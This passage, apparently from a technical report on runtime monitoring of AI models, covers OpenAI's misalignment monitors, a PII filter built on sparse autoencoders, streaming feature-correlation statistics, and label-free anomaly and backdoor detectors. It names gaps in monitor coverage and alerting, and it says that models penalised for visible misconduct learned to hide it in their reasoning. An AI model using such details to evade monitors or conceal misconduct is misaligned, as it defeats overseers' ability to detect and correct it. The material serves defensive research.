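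In the July attack, the monitors' coverage was a more basic problem than their accuracy. Diario TI reports that the attack began during internal cybersecurity evaluations for which OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning runs, evaluations and environments in which the model uses tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, states that monitoring also covers most internal and external uses of its frontier models.

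False alarms also limit the last stage, because people have to answer the alerts. High-priority alerts usually reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes, and some critical ones pause the affected work automatically. According to Diario TI, only alerts from frontier training can page someone at any hour. Other alerts reach people only during working hours, and OpenAI has turned paging off for internal Codex traffic. The company is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

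Outside customers get a different version of the monitor. When it flags their use of a model with tools, it can pause the conversation and prompt the user to review what happened. Companies can also have alerts sent to their own security teams. The monitor does not routinely send cases to OpenAI's staff. It covers requests with tools made through OpenAI's newer Responses interface, but not the older Chat Completions one. It may also have less context when a customer's contract forbids OpenAI from keeping data.

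When a monitor flags a sample during training, OpenAI keeps the sample and doesn't change its reward. OpenAI had found that a model penalised for revealing misconduct in its written reasoning could learn to hide the misconduct instead of stopping it. The monitors also run asynchronously, so training does not wait for an investigation to finish. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking the number of misalignment flags during training and using it to help decide whether to continue or change a run.

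OpenAI has published no detection rates for its probes. In its tests of the language-model monitors, those built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those built on the related models GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna. Diario TI adds that OpenAI had optimised the monitoring prompt for Sol, which explains part of the difference. More evidence may come from four independent assessors that signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Goodfire, will analyse model internals, concentrating on monitoring and debugging training runs.

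### Rakuten's filter for personal data

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes Rakuten's monitor, which Goodfire helped build. The monitor checks customers' messages to Rakuten's AI agents for names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses, so that Rakuten can remove these details before processing the messages further. It has no second stage to correct its mistakes.

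The activations come from a sidecar, a second model that processes the same message as the main one. Rakuten uses the open model Llama 3.1 8B. Because the sidecar has to process every message, it takes far more compute than a probe on a model that is already running. The monitor uses activations from layer 12 of the sidecar's 32 layers, so a server could skip the later layers if it used the sidecar for nothing else.

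An SAE turns each activation into a few active features out of 32,768. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then assigns each token to one of the four kinds of personal data or to none. The monitor processes messages in 128-token pieces that overlap by 32 tokens, so that an address is less likely to be split between pieces.

Goodfire trained its monitor only on synthetic messages to avoid using customers' personal data, then tested it on real messages in English and Japanese. The real messages varied more in format and length and contained a different mix of personal data. SAE probes found more of the personal data in them than probes on raw activations. This surprised Goodfire, because raw activations had mostly done better in earlier studies when the test data differed from the training data. The result may reflect an unusually large change from synthetic to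 real text, or Llama's limited support for Japanese. In tests on English text alone, the probes on raw activations did better.

The monitor reached an F1 score of 96 percent, compared with 51 percent when Goodfire prompted the same Llama model to find the personal data. Larger models could match the probe when prompted, but GPT-5 Mini cost about 10 times as much and Claude Opus 4.1 about 500 times as much. These figures come from Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, and cover only one task.

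For comparison, Goodfire also fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, to label personal data without probes. DeBERTa matched the SAE probes at finding the exact boundaries of each item and beat them when partial overlap counted as a success. DeBERTa would probably be the better choice for a company that needs only this filter. The sidecar makes more sense for a company that expects to add other detectors, because each new probe can reuse the same activations without changing the existing probes.

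## Computing correlations between features over a stream

The correlation between two features measures how closely their activations rise and fall together from token to token. An engineer would expect a feature for drug names to fire alongside one for medical terms, and might want to know if a feature for refusals started firing with them after an update. Some anomaly detectors also rely on correlations learned from normal traffic.

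A busy server usually can't store every activation and compute correlations later, but it can calculate each correlation exactly from a few running totals (sufficient statistics). For one SAE with 16,384 features, the totals for every pair fit in about a gigabyte. Deciding which correlations are meaningful is harder than computing them. Published accounts of live services that track every pair appear to be scarce. Most of the studies below worked offline, but the same arithmetic applies to live traffic.

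### Five sums and a count

Let x and y be the activations of two features on the same token. Over n tokens, their Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all n tokens. The result lies between −1 and 1, and it is 0 if the two features have no linear relationship. In this form, the server would need to know the averages before it could start adding. Multiplying out the top line removes the problem:

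Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) = Σxy − x̄Σy − ȳΣx + n x̄ȳ = Σxy − ΣxΣy / n

The last step replaces x̄ with Σx / n and ȳ with Σy / n. In the same way, Σ(x − x̄)² equals Σx² − (Σx)² / n. The server therefore needs only the count n and five sums: Σx, Σy, Σx², Σy² and Σxy.

Suppose the two features have activations (0, 0), (2, 1), (0, 0), (4, 3) and (0, 1) on five tokens. The sums are Σx = 6, Σy = 5, Σx² = 20, Σy² = 11 and Σxy = 14. The numerator is 14 − 6 × 5 / 5 = 8. The two factors under the square root in the denominator are 20 − 6² / 5 = 12.8 and 11 − 5² / 5 = 6, so r = 8 / √76.8 ≈ 0.91.

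In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) used these totals to compare two versions of a model on half a million tokens. Storing one activation per token for each of 16,384 features would have taken about 33 GB per version at 4 bytes each. Five sums per feature take 655 KB at 8 bytes each.

### Rounding errors and merging

The running-sum formula can fail when the averages are large compared with the spread, because it then subtracts two large, nearly equal numbers. For example, the numbers 4, 7, 13 and 16 have a sample variance of 30. Adding a billion to each should leave the variance unchanged, but in float64, an 8-byte format with about 16 significant digits, the formula gives −170.67, and a variance can't be negative. The squares are around 10¹⁸, where float64 can only represent multiples of 128, so rounding loses the small differences that determine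 the variance.

Welford's method avoids this by keeping the current averages and a centred sum C, which is the top line of the correlation formula so far. For each new token, the server computes

n ← n + 1
dx = x − x̄
x̄ ← x̄ + dx / n
ȳ ← ȳ + (y − ȳ) / n
C ← C + dx × (y − ȳ)

The last line multiplies x's distance from its old average by y's distance from its new one. On the fourth token in the example, the old average of x is 0.67 and the new average of y is 1, so C rises by 3.33 × 2 = 6.67, from 1.33 to 8. The same update with x in both places gives the centred sum of squares for x, and using y in both places gives the sum for y. Every number stays about as large as the spread of the data, so the server never subtracts two huge totals.

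Large services run on many machines, each of which sees only part of the traffic. Raw sums from two machines can simply be added. Centred sums need a correction for the difference between the machines' averages, which Tony Chan and colleagues worked out:

C = C_A + C_B + (x̄_B − x̄_A)(ȳ_B − ȳ_A) × n_A n_B / (n_A + n_B)

If machine A processed the first two tokens of the example and machine B the other three, C_A is 1 and C_B is 6.67. The averages differ by 0.33 for x and 0.83 for y, so the correction is 0.33 × 0.83 × 6 / 5 = 0.33. The total is 8, as before.

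SAE features rarely need this protection because they are zero on most tokens, which keeps their averages small compared with their spread. Dai, Desai and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling Count Sketch (ASCS) for Online Sparse Estimation*, found the same pattern in several large sparse datasets, where most variables had an average below 1 percent of their standard deviation. Entries of the raw activation are riskier, since some have averages far from zero. Subtracting a rough average, fixed in advance, from every value reduces this risk with little extra computation, because shifting the data doesn't change a correlation.

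Even with sparse features, the totals need enough precision. If a server keeps adding 1 to a total, a bfloat16 total stops growing at 256 and a 4-byte floating-point total stops at 16,777,216. At 10,000 tokens a second, the 4-byte total for a feature that fires on every token would reach its limit in 28 minutes.

### Every pair at once

Of the five sums, only Σxy is specific to a pair of features. Each of the others involves a single feature, so all the pairs that include that feature can share it. The memory needed therefore depends almost entirely on the number of pairs, which is m(m − 1) / 2 for m features.

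| Features tracked | Pairs | Memory for Σxy in float64 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 chosen features | 19,900 | 159 KB |
| 16,384, one layer | 134 million | 1.07 GB |
| 688,128, all 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B | 237 billion | 1.9 TB |
| 1 million, one large SAE | 500 billion | 4 TB |

Because the features are sparse, the updates take much less computation than you would expect from these sizes. If 100 features are active on a token, only 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs have a nonzero product xy, so the server can skip the sums for all other pairs. The updates take a tiny fraction of the computation used by the encoder that produces the features.

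Welford's update loses this advantage because a silent feature's activation of 0 still differs from its average, so every pair's centred sum changes on every token. At 10,000 tokens a second, raw sums for one layer require about 50 million updates a second and centred sums about 1.3 trillion. A GPU can perform that many as large matrix multiplications, but this would leave less GPU time for running the model. For both speed and precision, a server could accumulate raw sums over a block of, say, a million tokens, convert them to centred sums once, and merge the block into the long-run totals with Chan's formula.

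*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) compared every feature in each layer of GPT-2 small with every feature in the next layer, about 6 billion pairs, in an offline calculation. The 10 million tokens produced 3 trillion activations, too many to store, so the researchers added up the counts, sums and sums of squares one batch at a time. The resulting tables held four measures for each pair and took up about 100 GB.

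Many of the strongest correlations found were between near-copies of one feature. For example, a feature for panic and anxiety in the first layer had close counterparts in each of the next five layers, and the correlation between versions in adjacent layers was at least 0.96. A monitor that tracks pairs across layers would use much of its memory on these copies unless someone removed them first.

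Most pairs of features almost never fire together. Between two of the middle layers, 86 percent of pairs had ten or fewer joint firings in 10 million tokens, and at least 96 percent did in 2 million tokens. Balcells and colleagues warn that correlations based on fewer than about ten joint firings may be spurious. When they repeated the calculation with 100 million tokens, the correlations changed by only 0.00019 on average. But most correlations are close to zero in both runs, so this average gives little information about the rare pairs with strong correlations.

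### Following recent traffic

Totals that grow forever respond more and more slowly to change. After a billion tokens, a fault that began a million tokens ago has affected only 0.1 percent of the data. To follow recent traffic, the server can use exponential decay, multiplying every total, including n, by a number γ just below 1 before adding each new token. Setting γ to 0.5^(1/H) makes a token's influence halve after H more tokens.

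Shrinking 134 million totals for every token would again lose the benefit of sparsity. The server can get the same result by leaving the old totals alone and giving each new token a weight 1/γ times that of the previous one. All the totals are then too large by the same factor, which cancels in the formula for r. The weights eventually become too large to store, so the server must occasionally scale down the totals and the current weight. With a half-life of a million tokens and 10,000 tokens a second, doing this every hundred half-lives means doing it about every 2.8 hours.

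A sliding window instead gives equal weight to recent tokens, such as the last million, and ignores older ones. The server adds each new token's products and subtracts those of the token leaving the window, so it has to store which features fired on every token in the window. With 100 active features per token and 4 bytes for each, that takes 400 MB. A simpler version keeps separate totals for each hour and drops the oldest hour. A day of hourly totals for one layer takes about 26 GB.

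A shorter memory reveals changes sooner but leaves less data for rare features. With a half-life of a million tokens, the weights add up to about 1.44 million tokens. Two unrelated features that each fire on 0.1 percent of tokens would fire together only about 1.4 times on average in that much text, so a few chance coincidences could look like a large change.

### Chosen pairs and sketches

The simplest way to save memory is to track only features that matter for a known purpose. An engineer could compute all the correlations offline on a reference sample, choose a few thousand pairs, and track only those live. A small part of the SAE is enough for some tasks. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) detected unusual inputs using only 1 to 2 percent of the SAE's features.

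*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) comes close to using relationships between features in real time. Its method learns from text on permitted subjects how the features active in one layer lead to those active in the next, then flags text that doesn't fit these patterns. The evidence comes from benchmarks on Gemma-2-2B, not a running service. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) also proposes real-time monitors, but each one tracks a single feature.

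Monitoring only feature pairs chosen in advance can miss relationships that nobody expected. To find these, a server can keep a sketch, which is a small summary from which it can estimate a much larger table of correlations.

One method keeps a fixed number of counters for the most frequent pairs. A pair without a counter takes an empty one. If none is empty, the server subtracts the same amount from every counter until at least one reaches zero. *Frequent Directions* (Ghashami, Phillips and colleagues, 2015) explains that because each round of subtraction lowers every counter, no count is too low by more than N / ℓ, where N is the number of events and ℓ is the number of counters. A million tokens with 4,950 active pairs each produce 4.95 billion events, so ten million counters would undercount each pair by at most 495, even if the SAE had a million features and 500 billion possible pairs.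 But the most frequent pairs often consist of two features that are each common, such as those for commas and the word "the", rather than the features that are most strongly related.

**Count Sketch** estimates Σxy for any pair of features while storing far fewer totals than there are pairs. It arranges the totals in K rows of R. A hash function, which scrambles its input in a fixed way, assigns each pair to one total in every row and gives it a sign of +1 or −1. Whenever both features in a pair fire together, the server multiplies xy by the sign and adds the result to those K totals. To estimate the pair's Σxy, it multiplies each of the K totals by the sign and takes the median.

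The estimate isn't exact, because many pairs share each total. The other pairs have random signs, so their contributions cancel on average, and taking the median across rows limits the effect of a single row distorted by a very large pair. If three rows give 480, 530 and 1,900, the estimate is 530. Within one row, the standard deviation of the error is at most L / √R, where R is the row's length and L is the square root of the sum of all the squared pair values. To halve this bound, the server needs rows four times as long.

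This works well for a few large values among many that are almost zero. However, pairs with no real relationship still have small non-zero covariances in any finite sample, and a sketch adds up millions of them. Dai and colleagues calculated the effect under the simplifying assumption that this noise is independent and equally strong for all pairs. For p pairs, very few of them truly related, sharing multiplies the noise by about

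√(1 + πp / (2KR))

With five rows, each a twentieth as long as the list of pairs, the sketch uses a quarter of the memory and has 2.7 times as much noise.

Dai and colleagues reduced the noise with ASCS, which inserts every pair during an initial exploration period and afterward inserts a pair only if its current estimate is above a threshold that rises over time. The user sets a limit on the chance of losing a truly related pair. In a simulation with a 5 percent limit for the exploration period, ASCS missed 0.56 percent of such pairs at the end of that period. The largest test used DNA data with 144 trillion pairs, whose full table would have taken up half a petabyte. The thousand pairs that ASCS ranked highest using 2 GB of memory had an average correlation close to 1, compared with 0.35 for an ordinary Count Sketch of the same size.

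ASCS assumes that the data doesn't change over time, and Dai and colleagues advise shuffling it first. That makes the method a poor fit for live monitoring. If two features are unrelated during the exploration period and become related a week later, their estimated correlation is already below the threshold, so the server discards all the new evidence. Restarting the sketch every few hours would help, but each restart would require a new exploration period.

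**Frequent Directions** summarises the whole table instead of individual pairs. Let A be a matrix with one row of activations per token, so that AᵀA contains Σxy for every pair. The sketch B has the same number of columns but only ℓ rows, and its last row is empty before each new token arrives. The server puts the token's activations in that row. It then rotates the rows until they are at right angles, which doesn't change BᵀB, and subtracts the squared length of the shortest row from the squared length of every row. This empties the shortest row for the next token.

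Ghashami and colleagues proved that, for any k smaller than ℓ,

‖AᵀA − BᵀB‖ ≤ ‖A − A_k‖² / (ℓ − k)

The left side is the largest error in any direction, and no single pair's Σxy can be wrong by more than that. The right side contains the sum of the squared activations that remain after removing the k strongest patterns in the data. *Even Simpler Deterministic Matrix Sketching* (Liberty, 2022) gives a one-line proof for a version that works directly on the estimate of AᵀA. This version adds the new token's products, finds the eigenvalues, subtracts the ℓ-th largest from all of them and sets any negative results to zero. Sketches from different machines can also be merged (*Coresets and Sketches*, a 2016 survey).

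With 16,384 features and ℓ = 256, the sketch takes 34 MB instead of 1.07 GB. But suppose 100 features fire on each of a million tokens, each with an activation of 1. The squared activations add up to 100 million, so with k = 0 the guarantee allows an error of about 390,000 in any Σxy. Most features don't fire that often in a million tokens, so the bound is useless for most pairs. Each token also takes on the order of 4 million operations, compared with 4,950 for exact raw sums. Frequent Directions is better suited to dense activations and to overall patterns such as the table's effective rank, which is low when a few combinations of features dominate. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses effective rank to measure the diversity of feature combinations.

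### Features that are on or off

Often an engineer only needs to know whether two features fire together, not how strongly. The totals are then whole numbers, which avoids rounding errors, and 4-byte counts halve the memory for one layer to 537 MB. This method needs a threshold for firing. Balcells and colleagues counted a feature as firing when it reached at least 20 percent of its highest activation, because those maxima vary widely between features. A live monitor has no access to future activations, so it would have to take the maximum from an earlier sample.

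Suppose feature A fires on 200 of 10,000 tokens, feature B on 100, and both on 50.

| | B fires | B silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fires | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| A silent | 50 | 9,750 | 9,800 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Lift compares the joint firings with the number expected by chance. If the features were unrelated, they would coincide on 200 × 100 / 10,000 = 2 tokens, so the lift is 50 / 2 = 25. Jaccard similarity is the share of tokens with either feature that have both, here 50 / (200 + 100 − 50) = 0.2. The phi coefficient is the Pearson correlation of the two features when each activation is recorded as 1 or 0:

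phi = (n × both − A × B) / √(A (n − A) × B (n − B))

Here A and B are the numbers of firings, and the result is (500,000 − 20,000) / 1,392,982 ≈ 0.345.

These measures can rank the same pairs very differently. Lift is high for almost any coincidence between rare features. Two features that each fire once in 10,000 tokens, on the same token, have a lift of 10,000. Phi and Jaccard are low when one feature is much more common than the other, even if the rarer one never fires alone. If every firing of B in the example coincided with A, phi would be only 0.70 and Jaccard 0.5. The overlap coefficient, which *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) defines as the number of joint firings divided by the number of firings of the rarer feature, would be 1.

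Features often form families. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes groups in which specific features all fire with a general one but rarely with each other. For example, features for apples and bananas might both fire with one for fruit. An engineer looking for these families should use a measure of containment, since the phi coefficient between the two specific features could be close to zero.

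*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) uses the same counts to predict what else might change when someone turns a feature up. For each feature, it calculates how often every other feature fires at the same time, then uses entropy to measure how evenly those joint firings are spread. Entropy is low for a feature that usually fires with the same few others and high for one that fires with many different features.

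In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) linked features across layers only if the pair had a lift above 2, one feature also fired on a minimum share of the other's tokens, and the link survived in at least 80 percent of random resamples of the data. The lift requirement alone would have been weak, because two features that each fired 100 times in their 20,000 tokens would coincide 0.5 times by chance, so just two joint firings would give a lift of 4.

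### False correlations

Standard significance tests assume independent observations, but neighbouring tokens usually concern the same subject, and a feature that fires on one often fires on the next. Suppose each feature's activation has a correlation of ρx or ρy with its own value one token earlier, and this falls off geometrically over longer distances. If the two features are unrelated, n tokens give only as much information about r as

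n × (1 − ρx ρy) / (1 + ρx ρy)

independent ones. With both values at 0.9, 10,000 tokens are worth about 1,050, and the standard error of r rises from 0.01 to 0.031. A correlation of 0.03 then looks like three standard errors but is really only about one.

Engineers can allow for this by resampling whole conversations rather than tokens. They randomly draw as many conversations as the original sample contains, with repeats allowed, and recompute the correlation. Repeating this many times shows how much the correlation varies. Shuffling can also provide a baseline. To measure how long features persist, *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) counts how often a feature fires in both of two neighbouring chunks of a document, then subtracts how often it does so in pairs of chunks of matching length from different documents.

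Testing so many pairs also produces false positives. With 134 million tests and a cut-off of p = 0.001, about 134,000 pairs would pass by chance even if no features were related. Dividing 5 percent by the number of tests lowers the cut-off to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. If two features each fire 1,000 times in a million independent tokens, one joint firing is expected by chance, and the pair would need at least 13 to pass. Rarer features or less text would make real relationships very hard to confirm.

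With enough data, on the other hand, even trivial differences are statistically significant. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trained an SAE using a method meant to make its features more independent and measured phi for about 209 million pairs over 35 million tokens. The average size of phi was 7.5 percent lower than for an ordinary SAE, with a p-value far below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. But both averages were tiny, at about 0.0021 and 0.0023, and the test treated the pairs as independent although each feature appears in more than 20,000 of them. Levinson also trained four more ordinary SAEs, whose averages differed from one another by only about 0.00001. This small spread is better evidence of a real difference than the p-value, but the four averaged 0.00215, and the new SAE's figure is only about 2 percent below that.

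Mixing different kinds of traffic can create correlations that exist in none of them. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 tokens come from conversations about cooking. Two features each fire independently on 200 of those tokens and never fire elsewhere. They fire together on 40 cooking tokens, the number expected by chance. Across all 10,000 tokens, however, the number expected by chance is only 200 × 200 / 10,000 = 4, so the lift is 10 and phi is 0.18.

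Chan's merging formula shows that the false correlation comes from the difference in averages between the cooking tokens and the rest. The centred sum C is zero within each group, so the entire combined total is the correction for that difference, 0.2 × 0.2 × 1,000 × 9,000 / 10,000 = 36. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) similarly observes that features often co-occur heavily when the data mixes several concepts.

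In a live monitor, correlations can change because, for example, more people have started asking about cooking, even if the model has not changed. Keeping separate totals for each product, language or broad topic makes the cause visible, and the server can still merge them for an overall figure. Totals for ten groups would take about 11 GB for one layer.

Even a genuine correlation doesn't show that one feature causes the other to fire. Balcells and colleagues tested this by setting a feature to zero and measuring the change in a feature in the next layer. The size of that change was only weakly related to the two features' Pearson correlation.

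### Comparing two versions of a model

Streaming correlations can also show whether a feature behaves the same way after someone changes the model. Duan used them to study quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory and time. Engineers usually accept a quantized model if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stays close to the original's, but Duan also asked whether its features stay the same.

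The study ran the same tokens through the original and quantized versions of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B and applied an SAE made for the original to both. It then computed the correlation between each feature's activations in the two versions. Duan considered only features that fired on more than 0.1 percent of tokens and counted a feature as surviving if its correlation was above 0.9. Comparing the original with itself gave a correlation of 1 for every such feature, so the method itself didn't create differences.

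| Bits per weight | Pythia features surviving | Gemma features surviving | Change in Gemma's perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 14.5% | 12.4% | +46.1% |

At 7 bits, Gemma's perplexity improved, but almost a fifth of its features fell below the threshold. At 6 bits, nearly half fell below it, though no correlation dropped below 0.5, so rounding had degraded those features without destroying them. Features with high peak activations were the most likely to stay above the threshold. At 6 bits, 92 percent of Gemma's features in the top quarter by peak activation did so, compared with 5 percent in the bottom quarter.

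The percentages depend heavily on Duan's choices. For Pythia at 6 bits, survival would be 80 percent with a threshold of 0.8 and 44 percent with one of 0.95. The layer matters even more. The Pythia figures come from layer 4, but at layer 2 almost every feature survived at 6 bits and 95 percent did at 5 bits. These numbers suggest that an operator should test the layer a monitor reads, although Duan presents the second layer as evidence that the result is not specific to one place in the model. The study also simulated the simplest form of rounding, and the more careful methods many services use might do less damage.

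The two versions are easy to compare here because both use the same SAE, so each feature has an obvious counterpart. If each version has its own SAE, feature 512 in one does not correspond to feature 512 in the other. Stecher and colleagues faced this problem when they tracked features through training. They computed correlations between the features of successive SAEs, chose the one-to-one matching with the highest total correlation, and accepted only matches with a correlation of at least 0.5.

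A high correlation also doesn't guarantee that a monitor will keep working. If quantization halved all of a feature's activations, r would still be 1, but an activation of 4 would become 2 and no longer set off an alert with a threshold of 3. The operator can also detect this from the running sums, by computing the slope of the new activations against the old, (Σxy − ΣxΣy / n) / (Σx² − (Σx)² / n). Here the slope would be 0.5, so the operator could halve the threshold.

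## Detecting unusual activity without labelled examples

Unlike a probe, an anomaly detector needs no labelled examples of misbehaviour. It learns what ordinary activations look like and gives a high score to anything far from them, so it could flag an attack that nobody has seen before. In tests, these detectors usually do better than chance, but they fail on some models and tasks. They can also flag harmless text just because it is unfamiliar.

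### Distance from the average

The most common score is the Mahalanobis distance. The operator takes activations from ordinary traffic and computes their average μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each entry varies and how each pair varies together. A server can keep both up to date with the running totals described in the previous section. The score of a new activation h is

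D = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ makes a deviation count for more in directions where ordinary traffic varies little.

Suppose a monitor averages two features over each response, one for medical terms and one for drug names. Both have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and their correlation is 0.9. One response scores (13, 13) and another (13, 7). Every one of these values is 1.5 standard deviations from its mean, so a check on each feature separately would pass both responses. For two features, with deviations x and y in standard deviations and correlation r, the formula becomes

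D² = (x² − 2rxy + y²) / (1 − r²)

This gives D = 1.5 for the first response and 6.7 for the second, which has many medical terms but few drug names. If the features followed a bell curve, about 31 percent of responses would be at least as far from the average as the first, and about two in ten billion would be at least as far as the second.

With many dimensions, the covariance matrix becomes unreliable. Two hundred activations of 4,096 numbers vary in at most 199 directions. The measured variance in every other direction is zero, so Σ has no inverse. Even with more data, some variances come out far too small by chance, and a tiny deviation in those directions then produces a huge distance. The usual remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the measured matrix with a simpler one:

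Σ (shrunk) = (1 − α) Σ + α v I

v is the average variance and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Suppose the variances in two directions are 9.99 and 0.01, so v is 5. A deviation of 1 in the second direction adds 100 to D² without shrinkage and about 2 with α = 0.1. The Ledoit-Wolf method estimates a suitable α from the data.

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) avoids most of the problem by reducing each layer to one number. At the last token of the prompt, its monitor takes the change in the residual stream from one layer to the next and measures how many standard deviations each entry is from its usual value. The length of the resulting vector is the layer's score. The monitor then computes a Mahalanobis distance over the 28 to 48 layer scores, with Ledoit-Wolf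 shrinkage. Two hundred harmless examples were enough to set it up, and it changed the model's speed by less than 0.1 percent.

The researchers tested the monitor on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours trained into a model to appear only when the prompt contains a trigger. On two of four models, fewer than 1 percent of the attacks got through on average. The monitor also blocked 12 to 16 percent of harmless prompts, although the researchers had set the threshold to block 10 percent.

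### Reconstruction error

An SAE trained on ordinary text provides another score, the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² between an activation and the SAE's reconstruction of it. The SAE can reconstruct only the part of an activation that its learned directions cover. Suppose they cover only the first two of three dimensions. The SAE then reconstructs (3, 4, 0) exactly, with an error of zero, but it reconstructs (3, 0, 4), which has the same length, as (3, 0, 0), with an error of 16.

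This score can reveal a direction that is rarely active on ordinary text, but it can miss an unusual combination of familiar features. For example, an SAE with features for medical terms and drug names could reconstruct the (13, 7) response above well. Reconstruction is also poor on some ordinary tokens, so the operator has to compare each error with the usual range rather than with zero.

Chen and colleagues tested a refined version. They trained SAEs on safe conversations only, sorted these conversations into clusters, and fitted a small adjustment to the SAE for each cluster. They scored each new response by its reconstruction error under the SAE adjusted for the nearest cluster. The table shows results on harmful requests, toxic language and adversarial attacks, averaged over the five models they tested with at least 8 billion parameters.

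| Detector | Trained on harmful examples | AUROC | Detection rate at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Yes | 0.99 | 94% |
| Adjusted SAE, reconstruction error | No | 0.91 | 62% |
| Mixture of several bell curves | No | 0.90 | 61% |
| Mahalanobis distance | No | 0.89 | 48% |

At a fixed false-positive rate, the Mahalanobis detector found only about half as many harmful cases as the probe, although the AUROC figures look close. No label-free method was best on every model. The comparison favours the probe, because its training included labelled harmful data. The probe's lead could shrink or disappear on a kind of harm missing from that data.

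### Changes in correlation

The scores above apply to one activation or response. An operator can also check whether features have started to vary together differently across all recent traffic. Let R₀ be the table of correlations from a reference period and R the table from the latest window. A simple distance between them is

‖R − R₀‖ = √(sum of the squared differences between matching entries)

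Suppose the correlation between medical terms and drug names falls from 0.8 to 0.2, while the correlation between drug names and refusals rises from 0 to 0.5. Each pair appears twice in the table, so the distance is √(2 × (0.6² + 0.5²)) = 1.1.

Noise can hide a change of this size. With 200 unrelated features and a window of 10,000 independent tokens, each correlation is off by about 0.01, and the 39,800 entries off the diagonal produce a distance of about 2.0 even if nothing has changed. The same two shifts among these 200 features would raise it only to about 2.3. An alarm therefore needs to respond to a small rise that persists. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, does this:

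G ← max(0, G + distance − k)

The constant k is set slightly above the normal distance. With k = 2.1 and an alarm at G = 0.5, ordinary windows at 2.0 keep G at zero. Three consecutive windows at 2.3 raise G to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.6, which sets off the alarm. A rule that required a single window above 2.4 would not have fired. A lower alarm level gives earlier warnings but more false alarms.

Statisticians developed these alarms for quality control, long before language models. Xie, Xie and Moustakides (2018), in *Sequential Subspace Change-Point Detection*, had uses such as seismic sensors and video surveillance in mind. One of their methods tracks the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix in a sliding window. This eigenvalue grows when many variables begin to move together. Another method, a CUSUM, estimates the new pattern from the window because nobody knows it in advance. *Online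 Structural Change-point Detection of High-dimensional Streaming Data* (2020) notes that each variable usually correlates with only a few others, so a monitor could reduce noise by comparing fewer pairs.

How quickly a correlation alarm responds depends on the size of the change and on how strongly successive observations depend on each other, according to *Online Change-Point Detection in High-Dimensional Covariance Structure with Application to Dynamic Networks* (2019). That analysis assumes that the variables' averages stay constant, which isn't true for a language model whenever the mix of topics in its traffic shifts. *A spectral approach for online covariance change point detection* (2026) still describes research on live monitoring of high-dimensional covariance as relatively limited. A correlation alarm also can't identify which request caused the change.

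### Tests on "quirky" models

The main tests of label-free detectors on language models come from research on mechanistic anomaly detection, which aims to detect when a model reaches an answer in an unusual way. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the example of a model that predicts what cameras in a vault will show. The model might predict that they will show a diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because someone will tamper with the cameras. The output is the same in both cases, so a detector would have to find the difference inside the model.

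*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes an experiment with models trained to answer questions correctly when the prompt named Alice and to follow a flawed rule when it named Bob. The researchers fitted a Mahalanobis detector to easy Alice questions and tested whether it could separate hard Bob questions from hard Alice ones. The average AUROC was 0.95, according to the *mad research update* from EleutherAI, the research group behind the experiment. But a detector could have done this just by recognising the two names.

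In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) made the test harder by using 16 names of each kind. They trained the detectors on the easiest quarter of the questions, with four Alice-like names, and tested them on the hardest quarter, with twelve other names of each kind. The table gives the average AUROC over all detectors for each task, with the best single result in brackets.

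| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of arithmetic | 0.86–0.96 (0.98–1.00) | 0.89–0.97 (1.00) |
| City populations | 0.91 (0.99) | 0.49 (0.58) |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 (0.95) | 0.52 (0.58) |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 (0.96) | 0.53 (0.56) |
| Sentiment | 0.49 (0.76) | 0.53 (0.74) |
| Science questions | 0.52 (0.64) | 0.42 (0.57) |

No detector worked across all models and tasks. The best results also overstate how well the method would work in practice, because an operator without labels couldn't know which detector or layer to choose.

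The detectors failed on the hemisphere, implication and science tasks because Llama had not learned to behave differently for the two kinds of name, so there was no difference to detect. In the science task, over 99 percent of the correct answers were "true" in the easy questions and "false" in the hard ones. Llama did learn the flawed rules for populations and sentiment, but most detectors still did little better than guessing on those tasks.

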